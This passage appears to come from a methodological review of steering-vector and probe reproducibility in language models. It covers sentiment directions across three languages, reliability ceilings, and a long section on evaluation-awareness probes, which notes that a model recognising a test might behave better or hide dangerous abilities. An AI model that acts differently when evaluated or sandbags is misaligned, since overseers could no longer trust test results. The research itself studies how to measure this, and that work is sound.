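The robust estimator was less reliable when the contaminating behaviour resembled the intended one. When wealth-seeking examples were contaminated with power-seeking ones, it gave less weight to the genuine examples and turned the vector further towards power-seeking. The clean vectors for these two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.77. One of the less successful robust methods, which removes outliers completely, often removed none. A robust average is worth computing as a check, but the examples may still be flawed when it agrees with the ordinary average.

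### Different vectors with similar average effects

Braun's seven types of training prompt varied in whether they included an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two prompt types Braun compared. Sampling error cannot explain the lower values, because Braun built the vectors from the same 250 questions. Part of the cause is where Braun read the activation. At that point, the model is about to produce the answer if the prompt lacks one, or the token after the answer if the prompt includes one.

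Every prompt type had a positive average effect, and none was consistently best. Behaviours that steered well with one prompt type tended to steer well with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. The correlations were much weaker for individual questions, and some were negative. Two vectors could have similar average effects while changing different answers, so similar averages don't show that the vectors do the same thing. All the tests used the same prompt format, which may have favoured vectors trained on it.

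Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether the cosine between vectors estimated from two prompt wordings predicts how well one wording's vector works on the other. The study covered 12 tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capital cities, in six models. It estimated a vector from each of eight wordings per task and applied it to the other seven, for 4,032 combinations. After accounting for the task, cosine explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in accuracy. How well a vector worked on its own wording was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. However, Nadaf reports the best accuracy across layers and steering strengths, which could hide differences that would appear at a fixed setting.

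Similar vectors can also have similar effects. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds its vectors from features that a separate network extracts from the activations, rather than directly from a difference of means. Vectors built from two random draws of examples had average cosines of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. They reduced these behaviours by 0.175 and 0.073, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.003 across the two draws. A replication needs this kind of comparison, but two draws give only a rough idea of the variation, and both came from the same pool of examples.

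### Why different directions can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs cannot single out one correct steering vector. For a small change to an activation x, the change in the output scores is approximately

change in outputs ≈ λJv

where v is the steering vector and J is a matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each coordinate of x. Suppose there is another vector v₀ that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

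J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the vectors v and v + v₀ produce the same outputs. If v₀ is long, they can point in very different directions. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, so there are infinitely many such vectors. Observing that v changes honesty, for example, would not establish that v is the model's own representation of honesty.

The algebra is correct, but it depends on such a v₀ existing. Because J changes between prompts, v₀ would have to have no effect for any of them. The derivation also holds only for small changes, unless the later layers respond linearly.

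To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated vectors for five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 50 pairs of prompts for each trait. They added a random perpendicular vector to each one and used classifiers to score the trait in the resulting text. Scores for the original and altered vectors differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared each difference-of-means vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by no more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

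These results are weaker evidence than they appear:

- The perpendicular vectors in the main test had length one. If the steering vector had length five, adding one would leave a cosine of 0.98 with the original, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.
- The comparison with the direction of greatest variation measures the difference between two steered outputs. Two vectors that both steered weakly would pass it as well.
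- In a test on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.
- They infer that later layers ignore most directions from how few directions the activations vary along. Their estimate used 200 prompts, and with one activation per prompt it could find at most 199 such directions, whatever the later layers respond to. A direction with little variation may also still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection.

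Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of the raw output scores suggest that later layers do respond to the perpendicular vectors. Adding one as long as the steering vector v changed Qwen's scores 85–105% as much as v had, and Llama's 54–84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise instead that this change was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the difference between steering with v and steering with an unrelated random vector. But that difference includes both the effect of removing v and the effect of adding the random vector. If all three vectors had equally large and unrelated effects, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

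The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that quite different vectors can receive similar scores for a trait, even when they change other aspects of the output.

Two directions that are equivalent for steering may not be equivalent for ablation. Suppose that the direction w has no effect on later layers. Steering with u and steering with 0.9u + 0.44w then differ only in strength. Now take an activation with components a along u and 5a along w. Ablating u leaves a component of zero along u. Ablating the tilted direction leaves −1.77a, as in the earlier calculation, because the activation's component along w changes how much of u the ablation subtracts.

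### One direction with several effects

Conversely, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths, steering the model towards one task and not the others at each strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for their own task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated third task.

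The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions, and that a larger component along a direction means more of the concept. Hewitt's results are counterexamples to this as a general rule. They also show the limits of the Jv approximation, under which doubling the steering strength would produce the same change in the outputs, twice as large.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them until they had the desired effects. A vector computed as a difference of mean activations might rarely behave this way. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are not obviously more natural than optimised vectors, but accepts that some directions may still behave linearly. The experiments show that this behaviour is possible in common language models, but they don't measure how often it occurs with directions estimated from examples.

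The amount of a direction that ablation removes varies between inputs. If the direction affects different behaviours at different strengths, ablating it could change one behaviour on some inputs and another behaviour on others. Measuring the average effect on only one behaviour would miss this.

Researchers therefore need to measure both the cosine between two estimates and the effect of each. If the cosine is low but the average effects are similar, they should also check whether both estimates change the same individual answers. Similar average effects would support the claim that removing either direction changes the behaviour, but not the claim that either one is the direction the model uses.

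## Sentiment in three languages: accurate classifiers, unstable directions

Researchers often train a classifier on a model's activations and treat its accuracy as evidence for a concept's direction. Said and colleagues tested whether the direction is also reproducible when the classifier is accurate. They estimated a sentiment direction in English and two Nigerian languages, Hausa and Yoruba, and compared the direction's split-half cosine with a classifier's accuracy at the same layer.

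### Splitting the examples by topic

Native speakers wrote 100 pairs of short messages in each language, four pairs on each of 25 topics. Each pair has a pleased message and an annoyed one about the same topic. Said and colleagues ran the messages through three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and through AfroLlama, a model from Jacaranda Health. They mainly used the activation at the last token, but also tried averaging activations over all tokens.

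They used ten topics to choose the layer where directions from separate topics agreed best, and measured agreement on the other fifteen. Using the same topics for both steps would have favoured layers that scored well by luck. They divided the fifteen topics at random into groups of seven and eight, estimated a direction from each group and calculated the cosine between the two directions, then averaged the results over 100 such divisions. Averaging reduces the effect of how the topics were divided, but not the effect of which 60 pairs were used, because every division uses the same ones.

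All four pairs on a topic always stayed in the same group, since topics shared between the groups inflate the cosine. The inflation can be large. Suppose that pleased and annoyed messages did not differ consistently at all, that half of the noise variance in each pair came from its topic, and that each group received two of the four pairs on every topic. Averaged over fifteen topics, the shared error would have an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/30, and the remaining noise would add tr(Σ)/60 to each estimate. The expected cosine would be

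(1/30) / (1/30 + 1/60) ≈ 0.67

for a direction that does not exist. Keeping each topic in one group would bring it down to about zero.

Classifiers need the same precaution. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions, keeps each cluster of related questions in one split, because otherwise a classifier could predict the grade by recognising a topic such as parking. Said and colleagues trained their logistic regression classifier on the ten topics used to choose the layer and tested it on the other fifteen.

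### Agreement and accuracy

These are the results at the last token, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5:

| Model | English cosine | English accuracy | Hausa cosine | Hausa accuracy | Yoruba cosine | Yoruba accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 | 0.983 | 0.703 | 0.767 | 0.101 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.399 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 0.992 | 0.598 | 0.808 | 0.185 | 0.625 |
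| AfroLlama | 0.737 | 0.967 | 0.589 | 0.867 | 0.329 | 0.742 |

Every model had its highest cosine in English and its lowest in Yoruba. The models also split Yoruba words into more tokens, about 2.6 to 2.9 per word compared with 1.1 in English. With only three languages, Said and colleagues could not separate any effect of this splitting from the effects of other differences, such as the amount of training text in each language.

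The lowest cosine, 0.101, was for Gemma 4 E2B in Yoruba. By the Spearman–Brown correction, directions from two separate samples of 60 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.18 with each other, and each would have a cosine of about 0.43 with the population direction. The estimate from all fifteen topics would then be about 65 degrees from the population direction. Under the same noise model, raising their cosine to 0.9 would take roughly 1,100 pairs on nearly 300 topics.

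Even these figures may be optimistic. The 95% interval for the split-half cosine runs from −0.10 to 0.30, so there may be no common direction. If the split-half cosine were 0.30, the estimated direction would have a cosine of 0.68 with the population direction.

Said and colleagues did not ablate any of these directions. By the earlier algebra, ablating a direction that has a cosine of 0.43 with the target would leave 82% of the target component in an activation that has no component along the sampling error. Unchanged behaviour after the ablation would therefore not show that the model does not use sentiment in Yoruba.

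### Why a classifier can work without a stable direction

A classifier can be accurate as long as the two groups are far apart along one line relative to their spread on it, but the cosine between estimated directions depends on the sampling error in every dimension.

In the earlier invented model, a direction estimated from a single pair has a cosine of 0.24 with the population direction. But the true difference has a length of 16, so the group averages are 16 × 0.24 = 3.9 units apart along the estimated direction. If the noise is evenly spread, each group has a standard deviation of 0.7 along it. A threshold halfway between the averages would then classify 99.7% of new examples correctly. Ablating the same direction, however, would remove only 6% of the target component.

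Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, found a similar gap in real models. They generated stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as warmth and coldness, and estimated a direction for each pair. They measured classification by AUROC, the probability that a random story from one side scores above a random story from the other:

| Stories per side | AUROC | Cosine between separate estimates |
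|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not given | 0.994–0.995 |

The ranges cover different models. This comparison is more direct than the sentiment study's because the AUROC and the cosine are both calculated from the same vector.

The results also test the formula 1/(1 + q). A cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 with 8 stories implies a noise ratio q of 1.1 to 1.6. With 128 stories, q should be one-sixteenth as large, giving a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which matches the measurement. For 500 stories, the formula predicts about 0.98, slightly below the measured value. This may be because the two halves of the full set had more similar mixtures of languages and genres than small random samples do.

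Said and colleagues suggest another explanation for their results, though they did not test it. Different topics may express sentiment through different features, each good enough for classification. If so, there might be no single sentiment direction for a larger sample to find.

### Classifier weights as directions

A logistic regression also yields a direction, because it gives each coordinate a weight. Said and colleagues trained classifiers on separate halves of the evaluation topics and compared their weights. The weights agreed less than the differences of means did in all 23 cases where a layer qualified, and in 17 of them the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. For Gemma 4 12B in Hausa, the cosines were 0.15 for the weights and 0.61 for the differences of means. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because Said and colleagues had chosen the layers for the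 stability of that measure.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains why weights can be less stable. A classifier may use a coordinate only to cancel noise in another. Suppose one coordinate contains the label signal plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The difference of means points along the first coordinate, but the best classifier subtracts the second from the first, giving weights of (1, −1). Those weights depend on how the noise in the two coordinates is related, which the classifier also has to estimate from the sample.

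That paper trained each of 150 classifiers five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions of a classifier was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. Any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, so these cosines are higher than separate samples would give.

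### Twenty ways to divide the topics

Said and colleagues repeated the procedure with twenty divisions of the 25 topics, each time choosing the layer on ten topics and evaluating on the other fifteen. At the last token, English scored above Hausa and Hausa above Yoruba in all 77 comparisons where every language had a qualifying layer. This is weaker support than 77 independent replications, because all the divisions reuse the same messages. When they averaged over tokens instead, the order held in 56 of 65 comparisons.

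Individual values varied much more. For Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 in Yoruba and from 0.309 to 0.703 in Hausa. For three of the four models, the main Hausa result is the highest of its twenty values, so Hausa directions are probably less reproducible than the main results suggest.

The chosen layer also varied across the twenty divisions. For each model, the procedure selected four or five different layers for English, but between six and thirteen for Yoruba. A claim that Yoruba sentiment is most stable at layer 16 of Gemma 4 E2B, the layer that gave the 0.101, would therefore be unlikely to hold for a new choice of topics.

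The divisions cannot show whether other writers would produce the same direction. Three people wrote the messages in each language, each on different topics, so dividing the messages by topic does not separate the effect of topic from that of the writer's style. The study also covers only sentiment, and concepts that people express more uniformly might give more stable directions.

### A stable direction for the wrong property

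High agreement can also be misleading. Said and colleagues built a direction for sentence length by contrasting pairs that had more words than the median with pairs that had fewer. They accepted a layer only if the absolute cosine between its sentiment and length directions was below 0.15.

Without that rule, they would have chosen layer 2 of AfroLlama for Yoruba when averaging over tokens. Sentiment directions from separate halves of the topics had a cosine of 0.943 there, higher than any value in the sentiment table. But their overlap with the length direction was 0.997, so the seemingly very stable sentiment direction was almost exactly a direction for length.

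Pairing the messages does not prevent this, because it removes only what the two messages share. If one kind of message tends to be longer, every new sample from the same writers will have the same bias, and the effect of ablating the wrong direction could also replicate.

The cutoff of 0.15 was a choice, and moving it between 0.10 and 0.25 changed the chosen layer, or whether any layer qualified, in 8 of 24 cases. For Yoruba with averaging, no AfroLlama layer met the cutoff of 0.15, but one met a cutoff of 0.20.

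Vocabulary can cause the same problem. In Scherbakov and colleagues' English stories, words alone separated the two sides of a typical concept pair with an AUROC of 0.986. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns and estimated the directions again. Eight of the new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the other two had 0.91 and 0.78. Most of these directions therefore do not depend on a few distinctive words, though they could still reflect broader differences in vocabulary.

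### The reliability ceiling

Sampling error makes two concepts look less alike than they are, just as it does with two prompt wordings. If the population directions for concepts A and B have a cosine of ρ, the expected cosine between independent estimates is

ρ / √((1 + q_A)(1 + q_B)) = ρ √(r_A r_B)

where r_A is the cosine between two separate estimates of A at the same sample size, and r_B is the same for B. Even if the two concepts had identical directions, the expected cosine would be only √(r_A r_B). This is the reliability ceiling.

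*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same formula to compare how different models arrange concepts. If one measure agrees with itself at 0.80 and another at 0.90, the ceiling on their agreement with each other is 0.85. Dividing the observed agreement by this ceiling gives an estimate of ρ. According to the paper, however, a low ceiling amplifies noise, and a result above 1 means the assumptions have failed.

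Said and colleagues' comparison of original and translated messages shows why the ceiling matters. In Gemma 4 E2B, the directions from native Yoruba messages and from human translations of English ones had a cosine of 0.058 against a ceiling of 0.082, so the low cosine is almost no evidence about whether the population directions differ. In AfroLlama, the directions from native Yoruba messages and from machine translations had a cosine of 0.158 against a ceiling of 0.570, which is much better evidence of a difference.

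A cosine can exceed the ceiling if the two estimates share errors. This happened in all fifteen comparisons between native messages and the same messages translated into English and back. Scherbakov and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating each concept and its nearest neighbour from different halves of the stories. They could distinguish warmth from empathy even though the two had a cosine of 0.943, because separate estimates of a single concept typically had a cosine of 0.994.

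Shared errors also affect comparisons between layers. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, estimated directions for mathematical concepts from 35 to 90 texts each. The split-half cosine was about 0.70 in the middle layers, but the cosine between a concept's directions at neighbouring layers was 0.88 to 0.90. Directions built from randomly chosen texts, with no concept in common, had the same cosines between neighbouring layers. The residual stream carries sampling error from one layer to the next, so a direction that persists across layers may still be a poor estimate.

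### Two kinds of medical error

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, used a reliability ceiling to study how models represent how serious different mistakes are. They gave four models the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompt also stated how many times worse one kind of error was than the other.

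They computed a direction for missed cases by subtracting the average activation when a miss was twice as costly as a false alarm from the average when it was 20 times as costly. They computed a second direction the same way for false alarms. Costlier misses should push the answer towards "high" and costlier false alarms towards "low", so the two directions would be close to opposite if the model represented the costs that way. They would be nearly the same if it represented only the size of the number.

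Liu and colleagues got the ceiling by estimating the same direction from two separate halves of the patients. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the missed-case and false-alarm directions stayed near the ceiling for the first 30 layers, so the two directions were about as similar there as two estimates of one direction. The cosine then fell to about 0.8, which means the directions separated somewhat but did not become opposite. Liu and colleagues show the ceiling only as a line on a chart, but it cannot exceed 1, so the corrected cosine in the later layers would still be at least 0.8.

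The comparison is imperfect. The ceiling comes from half-size samples, which lowers it, and the missed-case and false-alarm directions come from the same patients, which may raise their cosine. Both make the ceiling easier to reach. The study also did not intervene on the activations, so it does not show that either direction affects the answer.

Splitting the patients also leaves the wording of the prompt unchanged, and the wording strongly affected the models' answers. Liu and colleagues tried three phrasings of the cost statement on each of the four models. Raising the stated costs moved the answers the right way for both kinds of error in only two of the twelve combinations of model and phrasing, both with the original phrasing.

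## Evaluation awareness: a direction that follows the prompt

In August 2026, Noël measured how much a direction changes when only the prompt's wording changes. Several research groups have estimated this direction to study evaluation awareness.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use (deployment). A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide a dangerous ability, and its results would then be a poor guide to how it behaves with real users. Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test, so some researchers look for the distinction in the model's activations instead.

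### The score and the dispute about model size

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) estimated a direction from multiple-choice questions that ask a model whether it knows it is being evaluated. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter for "yes" and once by the letter for "no". At every layer of Llama-3.3-70B, they took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the answer token.

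They tested the directions on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as coming from a test or from deployment. They scored each prompt by the average component of its activations along the direction. AUROC, used earlier for the story directions, measures how well these scores separate the two groups, with 0.5 meaning no separation and 1 meaning perfect separation. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.816. In the same model, five other sets of contrasting examples gave best AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829, an early sign that the choice of examples mattered.

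An AUROC of 0.2 separates the groups as well as 0.8 does, with the order reversed. The sign has no clear meaning here, because researchers build the direction from answer tokens and then apply it to whole prompts. The score at issue is therefore the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

This measure runs from 0 to 0.5. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) computed it for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that it rises predictably with model size. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, and cited reports that those models had seen test material in training.

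*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and found no such law. In Google's Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.256 at 2 billion parameters to 0.160 at 9 billion and 0.086 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose to 0.292 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.190 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models. The two studies shared only the Gemma and Llama families and tested different generations of each, so their trends are not directly comparable.

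### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as part of a test, such as a monitored trial or a certification, and six that present it as deployment, such as a private chat or a request to a production service. The task text that followed was identical. Each pairing of a test introduction with a deployment introduction gives one direction, computed as a difference of means, for a total of 36 directions per model.

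Two directions built with the same framings from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built with different framings had a cosine of 0.3749. Sampling error explains almost none of that gap, since the reliability ceiling is about 0.9995. The two halves agree so closely because the task text largely cancels within each pair of prompts, and most of what remains comes from the same two introductions. A researcher who used one pair of framings and checked the split-half cosine would conclude that the direction was extremely stable.

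The choice of framing also changed the relationship with size. Noël scored the directions in four Qwen2.5 models on the same prompts that the earlier studies had used. These results all use the monitored-trial framing for the test side:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
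| Request to a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Noël chose these rows because they differ so much. The −0.82 correlation comes entirely from the smallest model. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15, and it ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Both published trends fall within that range, so two groups could have reached opposite conclusions about the same models by choosing different prompts.

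### Dividing the variance

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, a statistical framework from educational and psychological testing. It estimates how far a score obtained under one set of conditions would carry over to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable (Kishore, 2026, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*). The kinds of condition that vary, here prompts and test items, are called facets.

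Each score is a sum of separate effects:

score = overall average + model + prompt + item + model×prompt + model×item + prompt×item + remainder

The model effect is how far a model scores above or below the average over all prompts and items. The model×prompt term is an interaction, the part of the score specific to that combination of model and prompt.

In the table, the four scores for the 0.5B and 7B models under the chat and agent framings average 0.204. The 0.5B model averages 0.002 above this across the two framings, and the chat framing averages 0.011 above it across the two models. Adding both effects to the average predicts 0.217 for the 0.5B model under the chat framing, but it scored 0.242. The difference of 0.025 is the interaction, which is more than ten times the model effect. These two framings are an extreme choice, so estimating typical effect sizes requires the full design.

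The generalizability coefficient compares the variance between models with the variance that could reorder them. If V stands for the variance of each effect, and a study averages over k prompts and n blocks of items, the coefficient is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×prompt/k + V_model×item/n + V_remainder/(kn))

A coefficient near 1 means that new prompts and items would rank the models in much the same way, while one near 0 means that the ranking would be largely new. The coefficient leaves out the prompt effect, because a prompt that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. Studies of absolute levels use a second coefficient, which includes the prompt effect and is therefore lower.

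In the Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The coefficient for one pair of framings was 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

These three figures imply that the model×prompt variance is about 47 times the model variance. The problem is easy to miss because the scores are fairly reliable for claims about only one pair of framings. For those claims, the interaction with the framings is part of what the score is meant to measure, and the coefficient is 0.018/0.021, or about 0.86. But the same data are almost uninformative about how the four models would rank under another prompt.

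Kishore gives a simulated example in which language models grade students' writing. Repeated runs with the same prompt and grading model agree at 0.91 to 0.94, but the coefficient is 0.74 when the grades have to hold for other prompts and models. Four runs spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88, compared with 0.78 for five runs of one prompt and model.

Researchers conventionally look for a coefficient of 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine framing pairs, if the true differences between models are as large as the published scores suggest. With the much smaller differences measured in Qwen2.5, nine pairs would give a coefficient of about 0.13, and no number of pairs would reach 0.80. The 36 combinations also contain less information than 36 independent prompts, because each framing appears in six of them. Treating the combinations as independent raised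 one of Noël's coefficients from 0.257 to 0.629.

### Choices that papers do not state

A score also depends on choices other than the framing. Noël wrote several implementations from a single published description and attributes 27.5% of the variance in the score to choices that the description leaves open. Reproducing Manek's values required finding three unstated conventions: which tokens to average over, how to encode line breaks, and whether to shorten long prompts. With all three, the values for three of four models matched to within 0.002. At one point in the project, a difference in line-break characters alone reversed the sign of a main result.

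Chaudhary and colleagues report a similar result in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They formatted the same prompts for one model with three chat templates, and the developer's default gave a substantially higher score than the other two.

An independent blog post, *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, tested another difference between the studies. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment when they built the direction, but not when they tested it. Chaudhary and colleagues included that instruction at both stages. Including it while building the direction lowered AUROC in Gemma 3 1B and raised it in Gemma 3 4B. In the 4B model, it also moved the best layer from the first to one near the end. The instruction's effect therefore depended on the model, and the post found this without using any of Noël's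 framings.

### What a content-free direction scores

Nguyen and colleagues compared their direction with a random one, which had an AUROC of 0.517 at a single layer. A random direction has many more chances to score well in a study that searches dozens of layers and counts separation regardless of which class scores higher.

Noël built a control that goes through the same search. In the notation used earlier, each question k gives a difference Δ_k between its two answers. The control multiplies each difference by a random sign before averaging:

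d = (1/n) Σ s_k Δ_k, where every s_k is +1 or −1

The prompts and the calculation stay the same, but the labels are now meaningless. In four Qwen2.5 models, directions computed this way reached 70% to 116% of the scores Manek had published.

The exact figure depends on the prompt format. Manek's released code contains two formats and no record of which one produced the published scores. The published score for the 0.5B model is 0.211. The control averages 0.148 with the first format, about two standard deviations below the published score, and 0.206 with the second, almost equal to it. Of the four models, one exceeded its control by two standard deviations with the first format and two others did with the second, so none did with both.

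Random signs do not remove the concept completely, because they rarely balance exactly and part of the true difference survives. Averaging also shrinks the noise, so by the algebra given earlier, the resulting direction has about the same typical cosine with the population direction as an estimate from a single pair. In the invented 4,096-dimensional model that cosine is 0.24, and it would be higher if the pairs had more similar differences. The control may therefore be too strict. Noël also tried random vectors unrelated to the prompts. For Manek's kind of direction, the two controls gave indistinguishable results, which suggests that this problem is small in practice.

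A random direction can score well because the test and deployment prompts look different. Many of the test prompts are multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are requests for tasks such as writing a message. A classifier that only counts words separates the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993.

Suppose the two groups' average activations differ by δ and the covariance within each group is Σ. Along a random unit vector in D dimensions, the squared gap between the averages is ‖δ‖²/D on average, and the variance is tr(Σ)/D. The dimension cancels:

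squared gap / variance ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ)

A large overall difference in format therefore shows up along nearly any direction, even in a very wide model. This formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at one layer, and Noël measured 0.599. The prediction is roughly right on average, but it does not match the differences between models. Choosing the best of many layers raises the score further.

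### Which published claims survive

Noël could apply only one correction to Chaudhary and colleagues' data, and the upward trend remained. Subtracting the part of the score that comes from searching over layers lowered the score's correlation with model size from 0.600 to 0.561. Testing whether the trend depends on the framing would require running all 15 models again.

Manek's suggestion that larger models recognise the context earlier is less secure. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model but only 2% of the way through the 14-billion-parameter model. Noël resampled the test prompts and found that the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. Many layers have nearly the same AUROC, so a small change can make a distant layer the best. The depth may still shift with model size, but the location of the single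 best layer is not enough to establish that.

Noël also found that two released score files store layers and prompts in the opposite order from the others. The direction of the published size trend depends on which order is correct. Noël took no position on this and contacted both groups about the files. Neither group is known to have replied publicly.

### How far Noël's own results reach

With only four models, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely if the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to model size. The 36 values, spread from −0.99 to +0.94, look much like that. Noël acknowledges that if the signs were random, there would be an 83% chance that every test framing gave positive trends with some deployment framings and negative trends with others.

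Noël replies that the trends are repeatable. Across 20 random divisions of the test prompts into halves, the slopes from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after the Spearman–Brown correction. Noise from the choice of test prompts would not repeat like this. Noël's original criterion, agreement in sign, fell short of its threshold, and Noël discloses changing it after seeing the results. The repeatability shows that each framing produces its own pattern of scores in these four models, but not that the pattern comes from their size, since the models may differ in other ways that interact with a framing. Testing whether size is responsible would require new models.

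Noël's coefficient of 0.018 also comes from only four models, so it isn't a precise estimate for Qwen2.5, let alone for language models generally. Even with five models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which calculated the same kind of coefficient using different benchmarks and supporting software, got 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

Noël therefore repeated the design on Qwen3 and on OLMo-2, a model family from another developer:

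| Models | Number of sizes | Range of correlations | Share positive | Variance due to model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The Qwen2.5 coefficient differs slightly from 0.018 because Noël recalculated it to match the other rows. In every family, the model×prompt variance exceeded the model variance, and some framings reversed the trend. But OLMo-2's coefficient is more than twenty times Qwen2.5's, and five in six of its framings gave a positive trend, so a real increase with size is plausible for that family. Noël estimates that ten framings would be enough for OLMo-2 to reach 0.80.

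Noël also designed the framings, whereas the theory treats prompts as a sample from all acceptable ones. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, calls that larger set the universe and reserves "population" for the things being measured. Kishore argues that the universe should exclude any prompt that changes the meaning of the task, because such a prompt is a different instrument. A private chat and an automated agent differ in more than whether someone is testing the model, so some of the variance Noël attributes to prompts may come from measuring different things. Noël replies that each published study also chose one contrast from this wide set, and that both studies' results lie within the range the framings produced.

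Prompts from other researchers can have an equally large effect. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) asked models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, in five prompt formats, two of them copied word for word from earlier studies. Format accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another. The reliability coefficient was 0.348 with five formats, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38. Hung measured answers, not activations, and dropped three of eight models because too many of their answers were unusable.

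### Format, context and scale

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether classifiers detect a test or only its format. Devbunova trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages, then rewrote the user messages as benchmark-style questions. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. Rewriting the original messages in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

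Training on both formats in both contexts reduced the error to 7.2%. This suggests that varying the format within each group, so that its effect cancels out, could also fix the direction. However, all the deployment messages came from one collection and all the evaluation prompts from others, so the new classifier might have learned to recognise the collections.

Behavioural tests give some evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models to identify conversations that came from tests. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in size, and training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. The prompt also affected the results, as telling models that they were in a test lowered AUROC in 21 of 35 models and raised it in 14.

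Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, propose that size changes how models recognise a test. They asked six models to explain their guesses about where a prompt came from. In the three models below 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations relied on the format or on artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, 60% to 66% did, and about a third recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match what it computed.

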